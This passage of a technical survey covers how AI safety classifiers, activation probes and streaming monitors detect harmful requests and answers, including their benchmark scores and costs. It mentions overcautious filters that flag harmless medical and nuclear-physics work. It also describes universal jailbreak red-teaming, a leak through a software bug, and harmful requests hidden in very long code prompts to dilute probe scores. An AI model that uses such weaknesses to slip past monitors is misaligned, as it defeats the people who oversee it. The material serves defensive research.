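The multilingual figures are averages, and scores vary widely by language. Across two multilingual benchmarks combined, Shieldstral scored 91.4 percent on English prompts, 77.9 percent on Arabic prompts and 55.5 percent on Indonesian prompts. It scored 94.1 percent on Indonesian answers, so it evidently can handle the language in some settings, and its low score on prompts may come from the kind of text or the way people labeled it.

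Llama Guard 4 does well on HarmBench but poorly on ToxicChat. HarmBench consists of plainly harmful requests, so a classifier has little opportunity to raise false alarms. ToxicChat contains questions that real users asked a chatbot, many of them harmless or borderline.

F1 falls when harmful messages are rare because precision falls. A guard that catches 90 percent of harmful messages and flags 5 percent of harmless ones would have an F1 score of 92 percent on a benchmark where half the messages are harmful. In a product where 1 percent of messages are harmful, its F1 score would be 26 percent.

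The method of averaging can also change the ranking. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 percent on English prompts for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competitor. But for each benchmark, the team chose whichever treatment of controversial prompts scored higher. Counting them as unsafe on every benchmark would have given an average of 86.2 percent, and counting them as safe would have given 86.3, both slightly below PolyGuard. Choosing the better setting is fair if an operator knows in advance which one fits the product, but finding out requires labeled examples from that product. Mistral instead averaged the two settings, which understates Qwen3Guard's performance for an operator who does know.

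Scores also depend on test conditions. The Qwen Team reports a score of 69.4 percent for Google's ShieldGemma-9B on ToxicChat, while Mistral reports 62.4 percent. On HarmBench prompts, they report 60.6 and 50.2 percent, respectively. Their results for Llama Guard 4 on these benchmarks are within a point of each other. ShieldGemma returns a score and Llama Guard 4 returns a label, so the gap might come from different thresholds, but it might also come from different policy wording. A one-point lead in such a comparison means very little, especially when the company that built the guard also ran the test.

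### Constitutional Classifiers

Public benchmarks cover harms from insults to weapons, but Anthropic built classifiers for a much narrower purpose, to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. These are much more dangerous than a jailbreak that works only once, because someone without training would need answers to many questions in a row to make one of these weapons.

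The method begins with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that describe forbidden and permitted content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid content about purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Classifiers trained without the rules on permitted content would tend to block chemistry in general.

A language model without safety training then writes questions for each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and rephrase these texts or insert them into known jailbreaks, and they use another model to invent new attacks. They also add harmless questions and answers from contractors to reduce false alarms. When the company discovers a new danger, it can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

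This process produces two classifiers, both language models with further training. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier checks the answer without the prompt and updates its score at every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their best-known results are split between them. The first was a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. The company invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could extract answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but a programming error in the surrounding software had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier correctly flagged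 the answer.

The second version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with new jailbreaks, the protected system refused more than 95 percent of attempts, while the generator alone refused 14 percent. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. These figures make the system look practical, but this version did not go through the 3,000 hours of human attacks.

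### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. An answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful when read with the prompt that gives its words their meaning. The input classifier reads only the prompt and the output classifier reads only the answer, so neither reads the two together.

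Anthropic's remedy is the exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then, at short intervals, checks the prompt together with the answer generated so far. The researchers didn't have to train a new model, because they could give the whole exchange to their existing input classifier. Guards from other developers, such as Shieldstral and Qwen3Guard, can also accept both a prompt and its answer.

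The experiment compared the old pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. The researchers set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. People then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

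| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

The rate fell by a little more than half. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Four attacks on the older system did so, and they took 27 hours on average to find. The exchange classifier also refused fewer requests in real traffic, 0.038 percent compared with 0.073 percent for the older system.

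The vulnerability counts are small, however. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four, and two or fewer would turn up by chance roughly one time in five. The two systems also protected different generators, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first case and Claude Opus 4 in the second. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that the strength of the whole system depends largely on its classifiers.

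The classifiers also differed in size. The old system used a smaller model to check answers than to check prompts, while the exchange classifier uses the larger one for both, which is why it takes 50 percent more compute. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a more capable model reading the answers, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of seeing the prompt. The case for the exchange classifier rests on these counts and, at least as much, on the fact that an output classifier of any size can't use information that only the prompt contains.

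### The case for and against a separate model

Operators can replace a guard as easily as any other filter, and they can often change its policy without replacing it. Rewriting a question for Shieldstral or a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard takes minutes, but classifiers trained from a constitution must be retrained when it changes. The same guard also works with generators from different companies. The Qwen Team used its guard to provide the reward when training a generator.

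A separate guard is also easier to audit. An outside tester can run it on thousands of labeled examples without access to the generator, and an operator can log every score and later check which threshold would have caught an incident. Some guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, write out their reasoning, which can help an operator find a badly worded rule. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy, so it isn't a reliable record of how the guard reached a label.

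The main objection to guards is that they require extra compute. A guard has to process text that the generator has already processed, and it does this for every message, although nearly all messages are harmless. Anthropic's first practical version added almost a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, and the exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. Cascades can greatly reduce the extra compute by sending only suspicious messages to the more compute-intensive guard.

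False alarms also burden users. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the safety filter of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sent 8 to 9 percent of the company's test tasks to a weaker model. A medical physicist called the model unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear", and other users complained that the filter had treated analyzing MRI scans as bioterrorism. These are individual complaints, and test tasks are not ordinary traffic, but they fit a known pattern. Google reports that an early version of its Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of comments, gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often appeared in abusive comments in the training data, and a classifier can learn to react to the word instead of the abuse.

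A guard may also be worse at interpreting text than the generator it protects, because operators want guards to be small and cheap to run. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI says that highly nuanced subjects are difficult for smaller classifiers, but in its own test with several policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking, a far more capable general model. On public benchmarks, Shieldstral ties with a guard nearly seven times its size. Specialized training can evidently make up for much of the difference in size when the text is short and plainly worded.

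That advantage is less certain for text that is hard to read. Mistral warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on encoded or transliterated text and very long documents, which a large generator may process without difficulty. An operator can use a bigger guard, which costs more to run, or a probe, which can use the generator's internal representations of the text.

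## Probes that read the generator's activations

A probe uses activations that the generator has already computed, so it adds very little computation and avoids the second pass over the text that a guard model needs. But a probe's weights fit the activations of a particular generator, so a developer has to train a new probe for every new model. Customers who use a model through a company's interface normally have no access to the activations and can't add a probe.

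### A score from numbers that already exist

The simplest design is the *linear probe*. For each token $t$, it multiplies every number in the activation vector $a_t$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then turns this raw score $z_t$ into a value between 0 and 1:

$$z_t=w\cdot a_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had learned the weights 1, 0.5 and −2 and the constant −0.3. The raw score would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the output would be 0.55. A raw score of 0 gives an output of 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system flags every positive raw score.

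A probe can use the activations from one layer or join those from several layers into one vector. Even a probe that reads every layer needs little computation. It does one multiplication and one addition for each number in the vector, so for a generator with $K$ layers of width $d$, it needs $2Kd$ operations per token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weights model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations per token. A small guard model based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 would need about 8 billion operations per token, two for each parameter.

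The assumed layer count and width appear to be wrong. A configuration of Gemma 3 27B on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The assumed 46 layers match Gemma 2 27B, the previous generation, but a copy of that model's configuration there lists a width of 4,608. With the Gemma 3 values, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token. The guard model still needs about 12,000 times as many, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

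Training a probe is less convenient than running one, because activations take up far more space than the text they come from. At two bytes per number, the layers of Gemma 3 27B together produce about 0.67 megabytes of activations per token. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probes use many layers, found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to load them from storage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, advise storing activations instead. Their probes at Google DeepMind use a single layer, so they could save the activations once and try many designs on them.

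### Labels for a whole exchange, scores for every token

A system needs a harmfulness score at every token to stop a harmful answer while the generator is still writing it. The training data only has labels for whole exchanges, and the early part of a harmful exchange is often harmless.

Two conversations might open with the same question about how factories make fertilizer, then move on to explosives in one and crop yields in the other. If every token gets its conversation's label, the opening question is labeled harmful in the first conversation and harmless in the second. A probe trained with an ordinary loss does best by scoring the question 0.5 in both, although the question itself is harmless.

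Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The first change is a *sliding-window mean*, which replaces each raw score with the average over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

The researchers averaged the scores over a window of 16 tokens. If one token scores +12 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is about −1.1 and the system raises no alarm. A run of high scores or a single extremely high score is needed to push the average above zero.

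The second change is a *softmax-weighted loss*. It calculates the usual penalty at every position but gives most of the weight to the positions with the highest smoothed scores:

$$L=\sum_{t=M}^{T}\lambda_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y$ is the label of the exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The penalty $\ell$ is the binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p$ for a harmful exchange and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one, where $p$ is the probe's output. The weights $\lambda_t$ sum to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal they are, and a very large value makes them all the same.

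Take an exchange with 100 scored positions, of which 90 have a smoothed score of −4 and ten have a score of +3. With $\tau$ set to 1, as in the experiments, the loss comes out as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 0.32 | 3.02 |

Suppose a probe gives low scores to 90 positions in an exchange and high scores to the other ten. If the exchange is harmful, the probe has correctly separated the innocent part from the dangerous part. Equal weights still produce a large loss because they treat the 90 low scores as mistakes. Softmax weights give those 90 positions less than 1 percent of the total weight, so the loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the ten high scores are a false alarm, which produces a small loss under equal weights and a large one under softmax weights. This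 suits a product in which a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

The probe still incurs the penalty if it scores every token of a harmful exchange low. The weights are relative, so if all 100 positions scored −4, they would count equally and the loss would be 4.02. The loss falls only if the probe scores at least one stretch of the exchange high.

When the trained probe runs, Cunningham and colleagues replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new raw score with the previous average. The software then has to store only one number instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try the moving average during training.

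### How much each choice matters

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The labels were graded scores from a Constitutional Classifier based on the same model, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available training data brought no improvement.

The researchers tested the probe on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector refused 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations, and counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and the detector never flagged it.

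The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller of two external classifiers, and nearly matched the larger one, which the company had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time:

- Without smoothing or softmax weights, the most attacks succeeded. Either technique helped, and the two together worked best.
- The softmax-weighted loss also beat training on the highest score so far in the exchange. That alternative resembles the way the product works, but only the highest-scoring position influences each update, which can make training difficult.
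- A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Much shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through.
- The probe on all layers let about 1.4 percent of attacks through, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

The last result suggests that useful information about harm is spread across the network's layers, so a probe on one layer misses some of it. But the test used one model, one kind of harm and a fixed set of attacks, and the attackers hadn't been trying to defeat this probe. The researchers also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Current models accept prompts many times longer, and length is a serious problem.

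### Four ways to combine token scores

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products. The probes they built checked only prompts and classified each one by combining the scores of all its tokens. They trained the probes on activations from a layer in the middle of the network, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short.

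The simplest method is the *mean*. For a prompt with $n$ tokens, the final score is

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot a_j$$

Suppose someone pastes 1,000 tokens of ordinary program code, each scored −2, and adds a ten-token request for an attack, each scored +6. The mean score is (−2,000 + 60) / 1,010, or about −1.92. With a threshold of 0, the probe doesn't flag the request, although each of its tokens scored high.

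An *attention probe* calculates a weighted mean and learns the weights. It first runs each activation through a small neural network to get a shorter vector $y_j$. Each of its heads, which work in parallel, then has a query $q_h$ that sets how much a token counts and a value vector $v_h$ that sets the token's score:

$$f_{\text{attention}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_{j}e^{q_h\cdot y_j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j}e^{q_h\cdot y_j}}$$

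This helps if the prompt isn't too long. If an attention probe with one head gives each token of the attack 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the ten-token request in 100 tokens of code scores +3.3 and the system flags it. In 1,000 tokens of code, the score falls to −0.67 and the request passes. In 900,000 tokens of code, each token of the attack would need 30,000 times the weight of an ordinary token to bring the score to zero.

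Attention probes still take little compute to run. When a new token arrives, the probe can update its result from running totals instead of recalculating the attention weights over the whole text, so total compute grows only in proportion to the text's length.

*MultiMax* is the researchers' own design. It drops the averaging and takes the highest token score in each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

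When a probe uses the maximum token score, no amount of harmless code can dilute a high score. But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such token about 59 percent of the time.

The *max of rolling means* is a compromise. It calculates an attention-weighted mean in every window of ten adjacent tokens and takes the highest result. For one head, with weights $\alpha_j$ and token scores $v_j$, this is

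$$f_{\text{rolling}}=\max_{t}\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

In the example, the window that covers exactly the ten attack tokens has a mean of +6 whatever the weights, so the system flags the prompt however long the surrounding code is. If one stray token scored +6 and the other nine in its window scored −2, equal weights would give a mean of only −1.2, but a head that gave the stray token enough weight could still cause a false alarm.

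### Attacks hidden in very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on attacks hidden in computer code. They placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last of several software projects. They built the harmless comparison prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also ran the same tests on three Gemini models, each instructed to classify the prompt.

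A central difficulty in this field is that defenders also ask about attacks. The researchers therefore included *hard negatives*, which are harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The table gives the main results in percent.

| Detector | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, short hard negatives | Weighted error |
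|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 14.09 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01 | 13.42 | 0.2 | 6.71 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 7.04 | 2.38 |
| Rolling-mean probe, run with MultiMax | 8.12 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 12.75 | 2.50 |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 9.74 | 4.76 | 1.72 | 5.37 | 2.53 |
| Rolling-mean probe (the selected design) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 6.71 | 2.64 |
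| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 10.07 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37 | 55.41 | 0.2 | 25.50 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 | 4.70 | 5.35 |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 11.41 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 16.78 | 8.63 |

On short attacks, the linear probe with a plain mean missed 13.69 percent and the selected rolling-mean probe missed 8.58 percent, a modest difference. On long attacks, the plain-mean probe missed 99.13 percent, the attention probe 87.88 percent and the selected probe 3.03 percent. A developer who tested only on short prompts could easily choose a probe that an attacker can defeat by pasting in enough code.

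Probes can also raise false alarms on long prompts. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.76 percent of harmless long prompts, and a larger version with 20 heads flagged 82.14 percent. The paper's text attributes false alarms on long prompts to the attention probe, but in the paper's table this probe has none and misses most of the attacks, as expected from dilution.

Training on long prompts also solves the problem. The attention probe trained on them missed only 1.34 percent of the long attacks. But a million-token prompt produces so many activations that the full training set doesn't fit in the processors' memory, and the training cost rose 22-fold. Both rolling-mean probes did nearly as well after training on short prompts alone.

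AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. The researchers started it from an attention probe. It tested about 2,500 designs and arrived at variations of MultiMax on its own. The final probe trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to judge the designs, so long prompts still influenced the probe's structure.

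The last column of the table combines nine error rates, of which the table shows four. In the combined figure, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a hard negative. In Kramár and colleagues' own table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error at 2.04 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21 percent. The rolling-mean probe run with MultiMax has an error of 2.50 percent, which contradicts their statement that it outperforms all the language models.

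The printed error rates don't exactly reproduce the last column. Applying the stated weights to all nine gives 3.1 percent for Flash and 3.6 percent for the best probe, so the researchers may have used a further step that they don't describe. Flash ranks first in both the printed column and this calculation.

The ranking depends on the weights. In an appendix, the researchers give missed attacks a fifth of their previous weight and choose the thresholds again. Two rolling-mean probes then have the lowest values, 0.87 and 0.88 percent, compared with 0.94 for Pro and 1.32 for Flash. The variant that supposedly beats all language models is still slightly behind Pro, at 0.95 percent. With this change, the selected design misses 16.71 percent of short attacks, about twice as many as before.

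Most of the uncertainty ranges in the table overlap, and the three best designs trained on short prompts are statistically indistinguishable, but they clearly outperform the mean linear probe. Probes are also more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models, so it can make sense to use a slightly worse probe on all traffic and a language model only where the probe is unsure.

A probe's error also depends partly on the random weights it starts with. The researchers trained every design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set, which lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Choosing a better design helped much more. A typical mean linear probe had an error of 6.4 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a typical probe of the best design.

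The more elaborate designs may be unnecessary for short texts. On 12 public datasets covering subjects such as ethics and the news, attention probes did about as well as any other design. The training and test texts in these datasets came from the same source, whereas the texts a deployed detector has to classify rarely come from the same source as its training data.

### Few examples, added instructions and the final layer

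When a new kind of misuse appears, a developer may have thousands of harmless conversations but only a few harmful ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked whether to train on all the harmless examples or keep the two classes equal in size. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent.

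When only one to ten spam emails were available for training, using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of a number equal to the spam emails raised the probes' AUC by an average of 4.5 points. In a second task, detecting dishonest answers, using 340 honest examples raised it by an average of 5.5 points. The advantage almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples. Each average covers the five best probes.

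The researchers also had a language model write more spam. Doubling the positive examples with this generated spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Increasing them ten or twenty times made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

The experiments don't fully support the paper's title when it comes to harmful content. Spam is easy for a language model to recognize, and the researchers kept only examples the model itself got right. When they tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra legitimate emails slightly lowered recall. The results make it worth trying a large harmless set when harmful examples are scarce, but they don't show how many examples a probe for weapons or self-harm would need.

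Developers can also improve a probe by changing what the generator processes. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's prompt to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe takes the activation at the last token of this instruction. The software then discards the instruction and the model answers the original prompt, so the instruction does not affect the answer. This method requires the model to process 29 extra tokens.

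They tried this on three open-weights models with 13 public benchmarks of jailbreaks, hidden instructions and normal conversations. For each test, they left one benchmark out of the training data and used it to measure how well the probe handled unfamiliar attacks. These are the average changes in AUC, in percentage points, compared with no added text:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
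|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as "A" or "B" | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as "malicious" or "benign" | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking for a meaningless choice between A and B worked about as well as asking about malice. The request to classify therefore seems to matter more than the criterion. But David and Fomin found that naming the real criterion improved recall when they allowed only 1 percent false positives, which is closer to how a product would use a probe.

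The gain was largest where the probe had done poorly. On Llama, the AUC for one benchmark rose from 80 to 90 percent, while benchmarks near 100 percent had little room to improve. Instructions also helped the attention, MultiMax and mean probes, though the best wording varied by probe. Unsuitable wording can lower performance, as when an instruction to read carefully reduced Llama's AUC on one benchmark from 83 to 63 percent.

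Both of these studies used simple probes on one layer. Khatri and colleagues instead used a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters to classify harmful prompts from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The network is large for a probe, but it runs once per prompt and took less than a millisecond. Its F1 scores were 99.1 percent on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0.

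On AEGIS 2.0, the probe scored slightly higher than WildGuard (81.9 percent), a guard model with 7 billion parameters. On BeaverTails, WildGuard scored 84.4 percent and the best guard scored 89.9 percent. The researchers took the guards' scores from other papers. They also trained the probe on examples from the same datasets they tested it on, an advantage that a general guard model may not have had.

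The near-perfect score on WildJailbreak is less impressive than it looks because Khatri and colleagues used only the benchmark's plain prompts, not its jailbreaks. They conclude that safety information in the model is "organized in linearly separable form", which would mean that a linear probe could extract it. The success of their six-layer network doesn't support this claim, because such a network can also learn patterns that a linear probe can't.

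They didn't try other layers either. Kramár and colleagues used the middle of the network, and David and Fomin used a layer about two-thirds of the way through. In the only direct comparison of how many layers to use, on Claude Sonnet 4, using all of them worked best.

Mitra has withdrawn support for all the empirical results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), including those on how jailbreaks affect probes that read activations from the first tokens of the answer. In a note dated November 2026, Mitra reports errors in the evaluation code.

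### Does a probe detect harm or only the topic?

A probe trained on bomb-making questions and cake recipes could score perfectly by detecting the topic of explosives. It would then flag a historian's question about the Blitz and miss a threat that didn't mention weapons. High scores on public benchmarks don't rule this out, because the harmful and harmless prompts in them often also differ in topic.

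A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which David and Fomin cite, gives reason to take the objection seriously. Its probes for malicious prompts reached more than 98 percent on familiar data, but they had learned trigger words and typical phrasings, and they failed on new data. David and Fomin argue that their own gain has another source, since the A/B instruction contains no words associated with attacks. The probe could still be responding to such words in the user's prompt, though, and the researchers don't claim that it measures harmfulness itself.

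Hard negatives provide a better test because they are harmless questions on roughly the same topic as the attacks. A probe that detected only cybersecurity would flag both about equally often. The probe selected by Kramár and colleagues flagged 91.4 percent of short attacks and 6.7 percent of short hard negatives, so it must use more than the topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged the same share of these attacks and 14.1 percent of the hard negatives.

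Topic still affects what gets flagged. The same probe flagged only 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts, so it was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless question if the question concerned cyberattacks. It flagged 11.5 percent of longer conversations that discussed security without ever becoming malicious. The linear probe with a moving average flagged 75.4 percent of these conversations, close to what a pure topic detector would do. The way a probe combines its token scores can therefore matter as much here as the information in the activations.

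The comparison with Flash uses few examples. Nearly all the reported rates for short hard negatives are multiples of 1/149, which suggests a test set of about 150 prompts. If so, the probe flagged about 10 and Flash about 21. The researchers also list hard negatives among the probe's training data. The result shows that a probe can learn to distinguish attack from defense in a field where experts have supplied examples of both, but not that this probe would do so in chemistry or medicine.

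The evidence from Anthropic is less favorable. Cunningham and colleagues set all thresholds to refuse the same share of WildChat conversations, but they report, without giving figures, that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. WildChat contains a broad mix of everyday requests, so a refusal rate of 0.1 percent there is a poor predictor of the rate in a university laboratory, where nearly every question concerns chemicals or pathogens. Before using a probe in such a place, an operator would need to test it on harmless questions from the people who work there.

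## Detecting harm before the answer is finished

Chatbots usually show an answer while the generator is still writing it. If a detector checks only finished answers, the operator must either withhold the text until the answer is complete or show users unchecked text. *Streaming detection* avoids this choice by scoring the answer as the generator writes it. But the detector judges incomplete text, so it may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or flag a harmful one after the user has read part of it.

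### One answer, checked five ways

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a recipe for making a poison after several paragraphs. Suppose this answer is 600 tokens long and the recipe starts at token 200. The generator writes 50 tokens per second, so the whole answer takes 12 seconds. The table assumes a perfect detector that recognizes the harm as soon as it checks text from the recipe.

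| Method | Added wait | Harmful tokens shown | Tokens processed if the answer stays harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at the end, text held back | 12 s | 0 | 600 |
| Check at the end, text shown at once | none | 401 | 600 |
| Check every 32 tokens, text shown at once | none | 25 | 6,072 |
| Check every 32 tokens, each chunk held back | 0.64 s | 0 | 6,072 |
| Check every token, stop after two flags in a row | none | 2 | 600 |

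With chunks of 32 tokens, the guard checks at token 192, before the recipe begins, and not again until token 224, when 25 harmful tokens are already on the screen. Checking in chunks also takes ten times as much processing, because each check starts again from the first token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulates this procedure with the ordinary version of the guard and finds that the guard's processing time rises steeply as the answer gets longer. A system can avoid most of the repetition by storing the guard's intermediate results, as Cunningham and colleagues do with their exchange classifier.

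Checking every token has the best figures in the table, but only if the detector can judge unfinished text.

### A verdict at every token

An ordinary guard model generates a word as its verdict, which is too slow to repeat after every token. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard instead has two small classifiers, called heads, attached to its last layer. One scores the prompt, and the other gives each token of the answer a probability of being safe, controversial or unsafe, and names the category of harm.

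HaloGuard 2.0, an open-weights guard with 0.8 billion parameters, has a simpler head:

$$p_t=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t+b)_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the guard's activation at token $t$, a list of 1,024 numbers, and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. A linear probe does almost the same calculation, but with activations from the generator instead of the guard. Each activation depends only on the prompt and the answer so far, so the guard has to process each token only once.

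Lenin and colleagues report that the guard uses 0.37 milliseconds of computing time per token when one graphics processor checks 64 answers at once. The delay is longer because each step processes one token from all 64 answers and takes 23.7 milliseconds, so each answer gets about 42 verdicts per second. A generator that writes 50 tokens per second would outpace the guard. When the guard reached token 200, it would be about 37 tokens behind, and the user could see all of those tokens before the flag. The guard could catch up by processing several waiting tokens in one step, and the researchers also expect further optimization to shorten the step.

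Evaluations such as the one in *NExT-Guard* (2026) count an answer as unsafe if the detector triggers at any point. As with probes that use the maximum token score, a single accidental high score could then cause a false alarm, so developers add a rule for combining the scores:

- Qwen3Guard needs two flagged tokens in a row.
- HaloGuard 2.0 stops at one token with a score of at least 0.975, or at two in a row with at least 0.70. The first condition lets it catch very short harmful answers, which a rule that needs a long run of high scores can never do.
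- The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, developed, stops the answer after $k$ flagged tokens, which need not be adjacent. Raising $k$ increased precision from about 84 to 98 percent and lowered recall from about 99 to 91 percent.

Anthropic's probes use an exponential moving average, which stores one number instead of the sliding window's 16 scores:

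$$m_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$$

Here $m_t$ is the new average, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the latest raw score $z_t$. Cunningham and colleagues chose this method for convenience and don't claim that it improves detection.

The moving average reacts faster than the window average but is more sensitive to a single stray score. Suppose a probe scores every token −2 until the recipe starts at token 200 and +6 from then on, and $\alpha$ is 2/17, a common counterpart to a 16-token window. The moving average rises above zero at token 202 and the window average at token 204. Before then, one stray score above +15 would push the moving average over zero, while the window average would need one above +30. An operator who trains with one average and deploys the other should set the threshold using the deployed one.

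### Labels for unfinished text

The loss function for Anthropic's probes needs only labels for whole exchanges. Developers of streaming guards have mostly tried instead to label the point where an answer becomes harmful.

To find where an answer becomes harmful, the Qwen Team cuts it off after each token and has several language models continue it. A token is a candidate if the ordinary Qwen3Guard rates at least 85 percent of the continuations as unsafe or controversial. This test alone would place the start too early, because a language model may add harmful text to a harmless opening. A larger model therefore also rates the cut-off text, based only on what is already there. The first token that both tests mark as unsafe is labeled harmful, along with every token after it.

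Li and colleagues use a cruder method. A language model labels each sentence of a harmful answer, and software then marks every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful. If "Hide the knife in the kitchen drawer" were labelled harmful, the software would mark even "kitchen". They first tried comparing a censored model with an uncensored one, and asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words, but found neither method reliable.

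For part of their data, Lenin and colleagues generate a safe passage and a harmful continuation separately and join them, so they know exactly where the harm starts without having to search for it.

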